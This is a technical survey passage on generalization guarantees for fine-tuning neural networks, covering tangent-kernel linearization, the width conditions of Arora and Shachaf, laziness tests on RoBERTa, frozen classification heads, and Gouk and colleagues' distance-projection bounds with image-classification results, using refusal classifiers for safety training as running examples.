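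The theorem can cover a small classifier with one hidden layer that takes a language model's internal representation of a request as its input x and outputs "answer" or "refuse", if the language model stays frozen. The guarantee then applies to the classifier's decisions on new requests from the same distribution. It does not cover the whole language model or any text that the model writes.

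## Very wide networks: fine-tuning as a nearly linear change

One way to bound the effect of changing the language model itself is to return to the linear case. A smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance, and fine-tuning may move the weights only a short distance. A deep network may therefore be nearly linear in its weights during fine-tuning, even though it is not linear in general.

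### The tangent kernel

Write f(W, x) for the score that a network with weights W gives to an input x. The gradient ∇f(W₀, x) lists how fast this score changes as each weight moves away from its starting value. The first-order Taylor expansion around W₀ is

f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ∇f(W₀, x)·(W − W₀)

The right-hand side is a linear model whose weights are the change W − W₀. Its input is the gradient, which has four billion entries in the running example. The score can still depend on the request x in a complicated way, because the gradient does.

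Training is in the lazy regime if this approximation stays accurate throughout. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) splits this requirement into two conditions. Each training step must change the score by about as much as the gradient predicts, and the gradient must stay about the same as before training.

Suppose gradient descent takes one small step on a training example x′. In the lazy regime, the score of another input x then changes in proportion to

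K(x, x′) = ∇f(W₀, x)·∇f(W₀, x′)

This function is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Training on x′ has no effect on the score of x if K(x, x′) is zero, and moves the two scores together if K(x, x′) is large.

The bound for linear models now applies with gradients in place of inputs. If no gradient is longer than B and the weights move at most a distance r, the bound on the gap is 2rB/√n plus the confidence term, regardless of width or depth. If the Taylor expansion is off by up to ε within that distance, the approximation error adds up to 2ε to the bound. For a ramp loss with a threshold of 1, an error of 0.05 in the score adds 10 percentage points. Theorems about very wide networks are a way to prove that ε is small.

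### Labels that need little movement

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved such a theorem for a ReLU network with m hidden units. Each output weight is fixed at plus or minus 1/√m. Gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, starting from small random weights, to minimize the squared error. Inputs have length 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1.

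A ReLU unit contributes to the gradient only on inputs that activate it. The kernel value for two inputs is therefore their dot product times the share of units that are active on both. With random weights and a very large m, this share depends only on the angle θ between the inputs, which gives

Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ)(π − θᵢⱼ)/2π

H is an n-by-n matrix with one row and one column for each training example. Its diagonal entries are all ½, because each input activates about half of the units.

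In the linear approximation, gradient descent reaches the shortest change in the weights that fits the labels y. This change is a weighted sum of the training gradients, Σ cᵢ∇f(W₀, xᵢ). The starting scores are close to zero, so fitting the labels requires Hc = y. The squared distance the weights move is then cᵀHc = yᵀH⁻¹y.

Since the diagonal entries of H are ½, every gradient has length 1/√2. Putting r = √(yᵀH⁻¹y) and B = 1/√2 into the linear bound gives the main term of the theorem. The training error is zero, so with high probability

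true error ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + a term of order √(ln(n/λ₀δ)/n)

where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H. The width m does not appear, and anyone can compute the main term from the data before training.

Each eigenvector vᵢ of H assigns a value to each of the n training examples, and yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ over all the eigenvectors, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of vᵢ. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues assign similar values to similar inputs. The weights therefore have to move much further to fit labels that differ between near-identical inputs than to fit labels that follow these eigenvectors.

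Arora and colleagues tested this on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. The correct labels aligned well with the leading eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. As the share of random labels rose, the main term also rose, almost matching the trend in test error.

### What the pretrained model still gets wrong

*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) adapts the theorem to fine-tuning by replacing the labels y with the residuals ỹ = y − f(W₀, x), the part of each label that the pretrained model doesn't produce. The main term becomes 2√(ỹᵀH⁻¹ỹ/n).

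Suppose two requests have input vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.9. The angle between them is about 26 degrees, and the off-diagonal entry of H is 0.9 × 0.428, or 0.385. The eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.385 = 0.885 for the pattern (1, 1) and 0.5 − 0.385 = 0.115 for the pattern (1, −1), where +1 means "answer" and −1 means "refuse".

| Starting scores | Labels | Residuals | Distance the weights must move |
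|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 1.50 |
| 0, 0 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 4.18 |
| 0.9, −0.7 | +1, −1 | 0.1, −0.3 | 0.85 |
| 1, 1 | +1, −1 | 0, −2 | 4.44 |

Separating the two requests takes almost three times as much movement as giving them the same label. A pretrained model that already separates them fairly well needs only a fifth of that. But in the last row, where the pretrained model confidently answers both requests, the weights have to move further than if the scores had started at zero. A developer faces this situation when they want a compliant model to refuse a harmful request that closely resembles a harmless one.

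The same arithmetic works for 1,000 examples. Suppose 500 requests are about cooking, with the label "answer", and 500 are about explosives, with the label "refuse". Let the dot product be 0.9 between any two requests on the same topic and zero between requests on different topics. The labels then follow a pattern with an eigenvalue of about 193, and Arora and colleagues' main term is 10.2 percentage points. Random labels on the same requests would give about 417 points. If a pretrained model already produces half of each correct score, Shachaf and colleagues' version gives 7.2 points. Their version uses a constant of 2 in place of √2, which would have given 5.1 points. The larger constant cancels the benefit of pretraining unless using residuals instead of labels shrinks the distance by at least 29%.

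The remaining term has an unspecified constant. Without that constant, the term is about 11 points in this example, where λ₀ = 0.115 and δ = 0.05.

Shachaf and colleagues assume that pretraining also takes place in the lazy regime, from random weights and with the same width. The matrix H is therefore still the one for random weights. Under this assumption, pretraining can improve the scores that fine-tuning starts from, but it cannot make the gradients more useful for the new task. The theorem does not account for the features that language models learn in pretraining, which are presumably the source of much of their value.

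### The width condition

In a wide network, the total movement of the hidden layer stays about the same as m grows, so each unit moves less. Few ReLU units then switch between active and inactive, and the kernel hardly changes. To guarantee this, Shachaf and colleagues require a width of at least the order of

n⁵‖ỹ‖/(λ₀⁴δ²) + n_S⁶/(λ_S⁴κ²δ³)

Here n_S is the number of pretraining examples, λ_S is the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix, and κ is the scale of the random weights before pretraining.

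With n = 1,000, the factor n⁵ is 10¹⁵. In the cooking and explosives example, 1/λ₀⁴ is about 5,800 and 1/δ² is 400, so together they multiply the requirement by another 2.3 million. The second part of the formula is larger, because even a million pretraining examples would contribute 10³⁶. A later step of the proof, which tracks the network's scores during training, contains ‖ỹ‖⁴ and can raise the requirement further.

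The hidden layers of current language models have thousands or tens of thousands of units. A layer of 50,000 units satisfies m ≥ n⁵ for at most eight training examples. A layer of 10¹⁵ units with 2,560 inputs each would contain about 640 million times as many weights as the whole four-billion-parameter model.

These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The theorem gives no guarantee for much narrower networks, but they could still behave almost linearly, in which case the limitation would come from the proof technique. The theorem also assumes a two-layer network trained on squared error.

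The choice of loss matters here because squared error reaches zero at a finite score, while cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct answer's score grows. If a model trained with cross-entropy can classify every training example correctly, its weights can keep growing as long as training continues. Shachaf and colleagues note that the starting point often helps in practice with losses like cross-entropy, but that it isn't clear in theory why it should.

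### Where distance misleads

The movement a new task requires is also not enough to predict how well fine-tuning will work. Shachaf and colleagues showed this in a setting where they could calculate the error exactly. One weight vector, θ_S, generates the pretraining labels, and another, θ_T, generates the fine-tuning labels. The model is linear, has more weights than there are fine-tuning examples, and has learned θ_S perfectly.

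Gradient descent changes such a model only in directions that the training inputs span. The fine-tuned weights match θ_T in those directions and remain at θ_S in all others. The expected squared error on new data is

‖Σ^(1/2) P (θ_T − θ_S)‖²

where P removes the directions that the training inputs span and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. An old error therefore survives only in directions that are missing from the training set, and it matters only to the extent that new inputs vary in those directions.

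For example, suppose the training inputs vary only in their first coordinate. Fine-tuning then removes all of the error caused by a difference of 3 between θ_T and θ_S in that coordinate, but none of the error caused by a difference of 1 in the second. The smaller difference therefore causes the larger error on any new input with a non-zero second coordinate.

The researchers confirmed the role of covariance in a simulation with 1,000 input dimensions, 50 with a variance of 1.5 and 950 with a variance of 0.3. They compared two differences θ_T − θ_S of equal length. With very few examples, the error was lower when the difference lay in the low-variance directions. With more examples, the error was much lower when the difference lay in the 50 high-variance directions, and it reached zero with far fewer than 1,000 examples.

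They also took linear classifiers trained on one pair of MNIST digits and fine-tuned them to distinguish another pair. With 15 training examples, their covariance-based bound had an R² of 0.89 with the measured accuracy, compared with 0.68 for squared distance alone.

Distance is even less reliable in deep networks. Consider a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by L weight matrices with no activation function. Suppose θ_T is ten times θ_S. The distance between the two vectors is nine times the length of θ_S, but they point in the same direction. In a 30-layer network, making the weights in each layer about 8% larger multiplies the output by ten. Shachaf and colleagues proved that, as the depth goes to infinity, fine-tuning reaches exactly the right answer in this case, even from a single example. A one-layer model fine-tuned on the same example still has the wrong scale in every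 direction the example doesn't cover.

Now suppose θ_T has the same length as θ_S but is perpendicular to it. The distance between them is only about 1.4 times the length of θ_S, but the deep network has a large error unless the training set covers most directions. The closer task is therefore the harder one in this example, although the result depends on an idealized starting point, in which the layers are balanced before pretraining, and on labels without noise.

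### Tests on language models

Since the width theorems don't apply to language models, researchers have to measure whether fine-tuning is lazy. Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class and five random training sets for each task.

Most of their experiments added a prompt that turned classification into the kind of problem RoBERTa had seen in pretraining. To classify a film review, for instance, the model filled the gap in "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". For each task, they compared ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier based on the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. They also computed the Taylor expansion at the fine-tuned weights and measured how much the kernel had changed.

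The kernel classifier consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of those 12, fine-tuning was approximately lazy. In tests on six tasks with 64 examples per class, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points without a prompt, compared with only 3 on the same tasks with a prompt.

These results support a loose version of the lazy regime. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and counted the expansion as accurate if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A generalization bound needs a small error ε on every score, which is a far stricter condition. Most training sets had fewer than 1,000 examples, and more data did not consistently make the kernel a better substitute for fine-tuning. When the number of examples per class rose from 16 to 64, the kernel's shortfall grew from 7.9 to 11.8 points on SNLI (judging whether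 one sentence follows from another) but narrowed from 24 to 15 points on TREC (classifying questions by type).

Malladi and colleagues argue that a good prompt makes the task a special case of pretraining, so the model has little left to learn. They proved that prompt-based fine-tuning becomes lazy as the width goes to infinity if an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task. Unlike Shachaf and colleagues' theorem, this one allows pretraining to change the features. But it is a result about the limit and doesn't give the width a particular model would need. Its condition is also a poor fit for safety training when the pretrained model readily complies with the requests it is supposed to refuse.

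More recent work treats laziness as something a developer can encourage. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning is not always close to linear. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights back towards the pretrained model. For squared error and a constant λ, they prove that after training time t

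‖W − W₀‖ ≤ 2G‖ỹ‖(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where G limits how fast the vector of training scores changes as the weights move. Without the penalty, the limit grows in proportion to t. With the penalty, it never exceeds 2G‖ỹ‖/λ.

They also bound the difference between the fine-tuned model's scores and those of its linear approximation. This bound keeps growing with training time even when λ is large, so staying close to W₀ does not guarantee a small ε after long training. A large penalty can also prevent the model from learning the task, and the researchers give λ = 50 as an example. The bounds they derive from the kernel's eigenvalues apply to the training error. They can help a developer choose which layers to train, but they don't bound the generalization gap.

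*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) assumes the linear approximation and applies it to one weight matrix at a time to design low-rank updates that imitate full fine-tuning. It cites a proof of the approximation for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights and squared error, but for pretrained language models it cites only experiments.

### How far training moves the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of post-training. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

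Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which the researchers include DPO and other preference methods, left 68.5–96% unchanged. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. More than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged.

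The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices in the network. In a DPO experiment, the researchers repeated the training from the same starting point but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. Every weight in the resulting model matched the first run's to within 0.0001. They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text similar to what the model already produces. Measures to keep the model close to its starting point, such as a penalty on departures from the reference policy, made little difference.

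If each changed weight moves by the same amount, the distance from initialization grows with the square root of these shares, so changing 20% of the weights instead of 90% reduces the distance by only about half. The size of each change matters as much as the number of changed weights, and it can differ between training methods.

Rounding may also explain some of the sparsity. The models store weights in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, in which neighbouring values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so a smaller update can disappear when the weight is stored.

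A LoRA update generally changes every entry of a weight matrix, but its rank is low, often 8 or 16. The sparse reinforcement learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had an average rank above 99% of the maximum. So an update can be sparse without being low-rank, and a bound designed for one kind of update is not necessarily tight for the other.

Malladi and colleagues proved that if full fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent is lazy, then so is LoRA. They also showed that the two methods then have nearly the same kernel on the training examples when the rank is large enough. In that case, the linear approximation predicts similar results from both, even though LoRA trains far fewer weights.

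The learning rate gives a rough limit on how far training on 1,000 examples can move the weights. Early in training, the optimizer Adam behaves much like a simpler method that moves every weight by exactly the learning rate at each step. The STAR-1 safety recipe takes about 40 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, so under the simpler method no weight can move by more than 0.0004. Over four billion weights, the total distance is at most about 25, and it would be smaller if some steps cancelled out.

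This limit has the advantage that the developer knows it before seeing any data. With r = 25 and n = 1,000, the linear bound's main term is about 1.6 times B, the length of the longest gradient, so it falls below 50 points only if B is less than about 0.3. Someone would have to show that the gradients are shorter than this for every request the model might receive, and would also have to bound the approximation error.

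### Training only a classification head

A developer can avoid the approximation error entirely by freezing the language model and training only a new output layer, or head. Let h(x) be the frozen model's internal representation of a request, and let v be the head's weights. The score v·h(x) is exactly linear in v at any width, so the bound for linear models applies, and it doesn't depend on the number of frozen weights, which is four billion here. With 1,000 examples, representations scaled to length 1, and v of length at most 5, the bound on the gap is 32 points plus 3.9 for confidence.

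Freezing the model hurts performance if its representation lacks something the new task needs. Shachaf and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a deep linear network starts from balanced, near-zero weights and is pretrained on a single task. Its first layer keeps only the one input direction that matters for that task. If this layer is frozen, fine-tuning can only rescale the pretrained model, however many examples there are. Pretraining on many tasks should make this less likely, and language models are trained on very varied text. But a bound on the generalization gap would not reveal the problem, because a head that does equally badly on training data and new data has a gap of zero.

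Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested their computed stability bounds on heads of this kind. The heads classified Twitter posts as hate speech or not, using representations from the frozen Gemma-4-E2B model, with 500 posts each for training, validation and testing. The head had a hidden layer of 16 units, so its score was not exactly linear in its weights, but the method doesn't require linearity. In the standard setting, training took 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.05, and gradient clipping limited how much each example could change the weights.

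The computed bound stayed above the measured gap in cross-entropy and far below the bounds from older stability theorems. The researchers describe it as reasonably tight, though they show the comparison with the measured gap only as curves. Tighter clipping improved the bound, as expected, since it reduces each example's influence. The researchers repeated the test with representations from Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

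The software averages its bound on the change in loss over the validation posts. Because it has only one training set, it then multiplies the average by a correction factor, which is about 3.9 at the default setting with 95% confidence. The validation step adds a separate margin for chance. With 500 validation posts and 100 different values for the number of replaced examples, the formula gives a final bound of at least about 15% of the certified range of the loss at the default setting, however stable the training is. Tuning the setting can lower this minimum.

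Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a guarantee for the particular head a developer has trained, rather than for the average gap, but it is much looser. With 500 training examples, it multiplies the largest certified change in the loss by about 56, and that change has to cover replacing the entire training set.

The 500 validation posts could instead serve as a held-out test of the finished head. This test would have the usual margin of 5.5 points and would place no limit on clipping, depth or training time.

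## Image classifiers kept within a fixed distance of their pretrained weights

Fine-tuning usually changes the layers below the head as well, so a generalization bound for the whole network has to account for how a change in one layer affects the layers above it. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) proves such a bound for networks of any depth and uses it to design a training method for image classifiers. The theorem does not require a very wide network or the lazy regime, and the starting weights can be any pretrained weights that do not depend on the fine-tuning data.

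### The theorem

Layer j of the network multiplies its input by a matrix Wⱼ and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, whose output never changes faster than its input. Gouk and colleagues measure each matrix by its largest absolute row sum, which they abbreviate as MARS (maximum absolute row sum). Let Bⱼ be an upper limit on this norm for both the pretrained and the fine-tuned matrix, and let Dⱼ be an upper limit on the distance between the two. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network within these limits satisfies

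true error ≤ training error + 4√(ln 2d) · c · ρ · C · (Σ Dⱼ/Bⱼ) · (Π 2Bⱼ) / √n + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The product Π 2Bⱼ has one factor for each of the L layers, like the products of spectral norms in other bounds for deep networks. The 2 in each factor comes from the proof. Pretraining mostly determines this product, because fine-tuning changes the norms of the weight matrices very little.

The sum adds up each layer's distance relative to its norm limit. If a layer has a norm limit of 10 and moves by at most 0.1, it contributes 0.01. A developer can control this factor during fine-tuning. If no layer moves, the factor is zero and only the last term of the bound remains.

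The number of classes, c, appears because the proof adds up the complexity of each class's score, so the main term is 100 times as large for 200 butterfly species as for two classes. For a ramp loss, the Lipschitz constant, ρ, is √2 divided by the threshold. C is the largest absolute value of any input coordinate, and d is the number of coordinates. Increasing d from 768 to 150,528, the number in a small colour photograph, raises √(ln 2d) only from 2.7 to 3.6. The main term is divided by √n, so four times as many examples halve it.

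With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 12.9 percentage points. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem covers the ramp loss but not cross-entropy.

### Peeling off the layers

The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity, starting at the top layer. Each row of the top matrix equals its pretrained value plus a change, so the score splits into two parts.

In the first part, the change multiplies the features from the layer below. A dot product is at most the sum of one vector's absolute entries times the largest absolute entry of the other, so this part is at most D_L times a measure of how well the lower layers can fit random signs. The proof then removes those layers one at a time, and each removal multiplies the bound by Bⱼ for the layer's weights and by 2 for its activation function. This leaves only the inputs and the random signs, whose largest combined coordinate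 averages at most C√(2n ln 2d).

The second part multiplies the same features by the pretrained row. That row is fixed, but the features still vary, so the proof repeats the split one layer down. Each layer adds a term with its own Dⱼ. After the first layer is split, only fixed weights and fixed inputs remain, and they contribute nothing, as in the linear case. The pretrained weights therefore affect the bound only through the norm limits Bⱼ.

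A second theorem, which holds only for ReLU networks, measures distance with the Frobenius norm, the basis of the most common fine-tuning penalty. Its bound multiplies each layer's distance from its pretrained weights by an extra factor of √k for every layer above it, where k is the number of inputs to that higher layer. In a 12-layer network with 768 inputs per layer, the extra factor for the first layer is about 7 × 10¹⁵.

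The choice of norm matters especially for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. The matrix for such a layer contains a copy of the filter for each position, so doubling the height and width of the image doubles the Frobenius norm. No row contains the same filter weight twice, so the MARS norm stays the same.

### A 12-layer example

Suppose a network has 12 layers, each with a norm limit of 1 and a relative distance of 0.01. Similar distances are realistic for safety training. Under the simplified version of Adam used earlier, the STAR-1 recipe moves no weight by more than 0.0004, so the absolute changes in a row of 2,560 weights sum to at most about 1. If those weights have an average absolute value of 0.02, their absolute values sum to about 51, so the relative distance is at most 0.02.

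Let there be two classes, 768 input coordinates no larger than 1, a loss with ρ = 1, and 1,000 examples. The relative distances add up to 0.12 and the product is 2¹², or 4,096. The main term is

4 × 2.71 × 2 × 0.12 × 4,096 / 31.6 ≈ 337

or about 33,700 percentage points. To reduce it to 0.1, each layer's relative distance would have to be about 0.000003. The whole bound would still exceed 0.1 because the confidence term alone is 0.129.

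Such small movements would also be useless because they would barely change the network's scores. In a ReLU network, fine-tuning within these distances can change a score by at most C · (Σ Dⱼ/Bⱼ) · (Π Bⱼ), which is 0.12 in the original example and less than 0.00004 with the smaller distances. For 12 layers and 1,000 examples, the theorem's main term is about 2,800 times this maximum change, whatever the norms are. If fine-tuning has to change some score by 1, the main term is therefore at least 2,800, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 790 billion examples.

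The limit on the scores gives a much better guarantee by itself. If no score moves by more than 0.12, the loss on any example changes by at most 0.17. By Hoeffding's inequality, the pretrained model's gap is at most 3.9 points. The training error and the true error can each change by up to 17 points, so the fine-tuned model's gap is at most 38 points.

The factors of 2 explain why the theorem does so much worse. The proof doesn't need all of them, because the fixed pretrained weights above a moving layer don't add any. Layer j's movement needs only a factor of 2 to the power of j − 1, but the published theorem uses the larger 2¹² for every layer. Keeping the smaller factors reduces 337 to 28, and with no factors of 2 the main term would be 0.08. Gouk and colleagues note that a 2018 technique by Noah Golowich and colleagues can sometimes remove most of the dependence on depth.

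But real layers have norms well above 1. In a row of 768 weights with an average absolute value of 0.02, the absolute values sum to about 15, and 12 such layers multiply the bound by about 10¹⁴ if the relative distances stay the same.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) show how large such products become in a language model. They trained models with 145 million weights while limiting the norm of every weight matrix, and calculated an upper bound on how much a change in the input could affect the output. A model with a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary model raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, but the largest activation inside that model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The worst case would require every layer to amplify the same change as much as it can, which evidently doesn't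 happen on ordinary text. Generalization bounds that replace the product with measured curvature try to exploit this.

### Projecting the weights back

Gouk and colleagues used the bound to design a simple training method. The developer chooses a radius γ for each layer. After every optimizer step, the method adds up the absolute changes from the pretrained weights in each row of the weight matrix. If the total exceeds γ, the method scales the whole change down until the total equals γ. For example, with γ = 0.2, a change of (0.3, −0.1) has a total of 0.4 and becomes (0.15, −0.05). The Frobenius version instead limits the Frobenius norm of the change in the whole matrix.

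Shrinking a row this way is fast on graphics processors and always satisfies the constraint, but it does not give the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance. Gouk and colleagues used one radius for all the pretrained layers and another for the new output layer, and chose both by validation loss in 20 search steps.

The more common approach is to add a penalty to the training loss, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did. L2-SP, a widely used penalty, has the same squared Euclidean form. For linear models with a convex loss, a penalty and a constraint are interchangeable, since every penalty strength λ corresponds to some radius γ with the same solution. The argument applies only at a stationary point of the penalized loss, where its gradient is zero.

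Developers usually stop training a deep network when its accuracy levels off, which can happen long before the loss settles. Gouk and colleagues observed this when they trained classifiers with a MARS penalty on photographs of pets. With a penalty, λ alone therefore doesn't determine the final distance, which also depends on when training stops. Projection keeps the network inside the ball at every step, whether or not training has converged. In the same experiment, many layers of the projected networks ended up at the limit, which did not happen with the penalty. *LARGO* (2025), a paper on a low-rank fine-tuning method, makes the same argument for projection.

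Choosing projection or a penalty makes little difference to the guarantee, because a developer who used a penalty can measure the final distance from the pretrained weights and apply a version of the bound that covers many radii at once. Experiments are needed to show whether projection produces more accurate models.

### Accuracy on seven image datasets

Gouk and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-101, an image network with about 100 layers that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran each method five times and measured accuracy on separate test images.

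| Dataset | Fine-tuning images | No distance control | Euclidean penalty | Euclidean projection | MARS penalty | MARS projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 51.8% | 60.2% | 69.6% | 58.5% | 72.0% |
| Butterflies | 10,270 | 70.0% | 76.6% | 78.0% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 76.7% | 83.1% | 86.9% | 75.9% | 87.4% |
| Pets | 4,000 | 84.2% | 86.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
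| Faces of public figures | 12,178 | 75.4% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 88.8% |
| Textures | 3,760 | 66.2% | 69.9% | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| General objects | 12,800 | 75.3% | 79.9% | 78.5% | 79.2% | 79.1% |

MARS projection raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. Projection beat a penalty that used the same norm in 12 of 14 comparisons. With projection, the MARS norm beat the Euclidean norm on five of the seven datasets.

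The advantage disappeared in a second comparison, which followed the setup of an earlier method, DELTA, and included random crops and flips. MARS projection reached 88.7% on dog breeds, 79.6% on birds and 86.3% on food, while the Euclidean penalty reached 88.3%, 79.5% and 86.4%. Gouk and colleagues suspect this is because the evaluation datasets overlap with ImageNet, so any method that stays close to the pretrained weights does well. They had left the dogs and birds out of their main experiments because of this overlap, which can also break the theorem's independence condition.

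A later replication also found a smaller advantage for projection. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (Li and Zhang, 2021) fine-tuned ResNet-101 on seven datasets, with random crops and flips throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 74.0% on aircraft, compared with 51.8% in Gouk and colleagues' experiment, and Euclidean projection added only 0.9 points. The Euclidean penalty beat Euclidean projection on five of the seven datasets, by up to 2.5 points. The large gains in the table may therefore be due in large part to a weak baseline.

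### Different radii for different layers

Li and Zhang also measured how far each layer moves in ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, the upper layers moved much further than the lower ones, so a single radius for all layers constrained only the upper ones. They therefore gave higher layers a larger radius, with one value for each of a ResNet's four blocks.

The theoretical argument is a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior centred on the pretrained weights, so its divergence term is proportional to Σ Dⱼ², the sum of the squared Frobenius radii. Limiting the effect of the noise on the output brings back a product of layer norms, but here the norms are spectral and the product has no factors of 2.

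Layer-wise radii reduced Σ Dⱼ² on six of the seven datasets, including from 2,465 to 250 on aircraft, but raised it from 2,480 to 4,150 on cars. These sums can't establish that the bound is non-vacuous without the other factors, although Li and Zhang offer them as evidence that it is. The smallest sum was 20.7, on 10,800 photographs of dogs. Even if every spectral norm were 1, the bound for ResNet-101 would exceed 4,000.

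The method's practical results are more convincing, particularly when some labels are wrong. The weights have to move further to fit random labels, so limiting that distance should make the labels harder to memorize. Li and Zhang randomly changed between 20% and 80% of the labels in a set of 4,824 photographs of indoor scenes and tested on correctly labelled images. Their full method, RegSL, combines a separate distance limit for each layer with self-labelling, which replaces labels that conflict with the network's confident predictions and gives less weight to examples with a high loss.

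| Method (ResNet-18) | 20% wrong labels | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.0% | 57.5% | 44.6% | 27.1% |
| One radius for all layers | 69.5% | 62.7% | 51.2% | 30.2% |
| Layer-wise radii only | 70.2% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 32.5% |
| Self-labelling only | 71.9% | 67.8% | 57.2% | 33.8% |
| RegSL | 72.5% | 68.1% | 57.6% | 34.1% |

Layer-wise radii added 5 to 10 points to ordinary fine-tuning, but less than one point once self-labelling was in place. The distance limit mattered far more for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With 80% of the labels wrong, regularization alone raised its accuracy from 32.1% to 63.0%, while self-labelling alone raised it to 41.7%.

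Distance limits can also lower accuracy. On five sentence-classification tasks with 40% of the labels wrong, setting the same distance limit on every layer improved a small text network by 0.5 to 2.7 points on four tasks. On the fifth, which separates subjective from objective sentences, the limit lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 72.1%.

Later methods choose the radii automatically. *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) learns one for each layer from validation data, and *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) does so without separate validation data. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) returns to penalties but applies them only when a certain condition is met, because L2-SP constantly pulls every weight toward its pretrained value.

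Choosing the radii from the training data enlarges the confidence term. With 1,000 examples and 20 possible radii for each of 12 layers, the union bound raises this term from 12.9 to 42 percentage points.

### Starting weights from a formula

The theorem's independence condition is hard to check for a model pretrained on trillions of words, but it holds automatically if the starting weights come from a formula. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, built texture classifiers this way. Their starting weights implement the wavelet scattering transform, which uses fixed filters to detect patterns of different sizes and orientations and averages the strength of the responses over the image. Training then adjusts the filters and penalizes moving them away from their starting values.

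A corollary in the paper covers all networks whose weights lie within a Euclidean distance r of the start. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ margin error + 4√( (r² h ln(4Lh)/τ² + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

The margin error is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, L is the number of weight matrices, and h is the largest number of rows or columns in any of them. The quantity τ measures stability. For every network in the ball, adding noise with a spectral norm of up to τ to every matrix must change every score by less than γ/4.

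The product of norms is implicit in τ, because networks that strongly amplify changes can tolerate only a little noise. The scattering filters limit this amplification, since their spectral norms are at most 1 and those of the trained filters are at most 1 + r. Still, with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound adds 43 points even when r is zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as an "a priori design principle" and don't use it as a certificate. They point out that held-out data can measure performance directly.

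Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values had mixed success as a design principle. With about 900 texture photographs, the strongest penalty reduced the generalization gap from 62.2 to 58.1 points, but test accuracy fell from 31.5% to 30.8%. On the full training set of MINC-2500, a collection of photographs of materials, the gap fell from 20.2 to 3.0 points because the network fitted its training images much less closely, and test accuracy fell from 57.2% to 50.0%. On the full training set of satellite images, the gap grew from 5.4 to 6.7 points.

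Across four datasets and 31 combinations of dataset and training-set size, the strongest penalty always gave lower test accuracy than no penalty. The choice of starting weights mattered more than the penalty. On the 900 texture photographs, the same network reached only 20.5% accuracy when it started from random weights.

### Can such a loose bound justify the method?

Gouk and colleagues concede that their bounds are too loose to guarantee performance or to choose between models. They computed the bounds for a small convolutional network trained from random weights on MNIST. The MARS bound was orders of magnitude smaller than the Frobenius and spectral bounds, but still too large to be useful. For the pets classifier, a held-out bound computed from the 3,390 test images has a margin of 2.1 percentage points.

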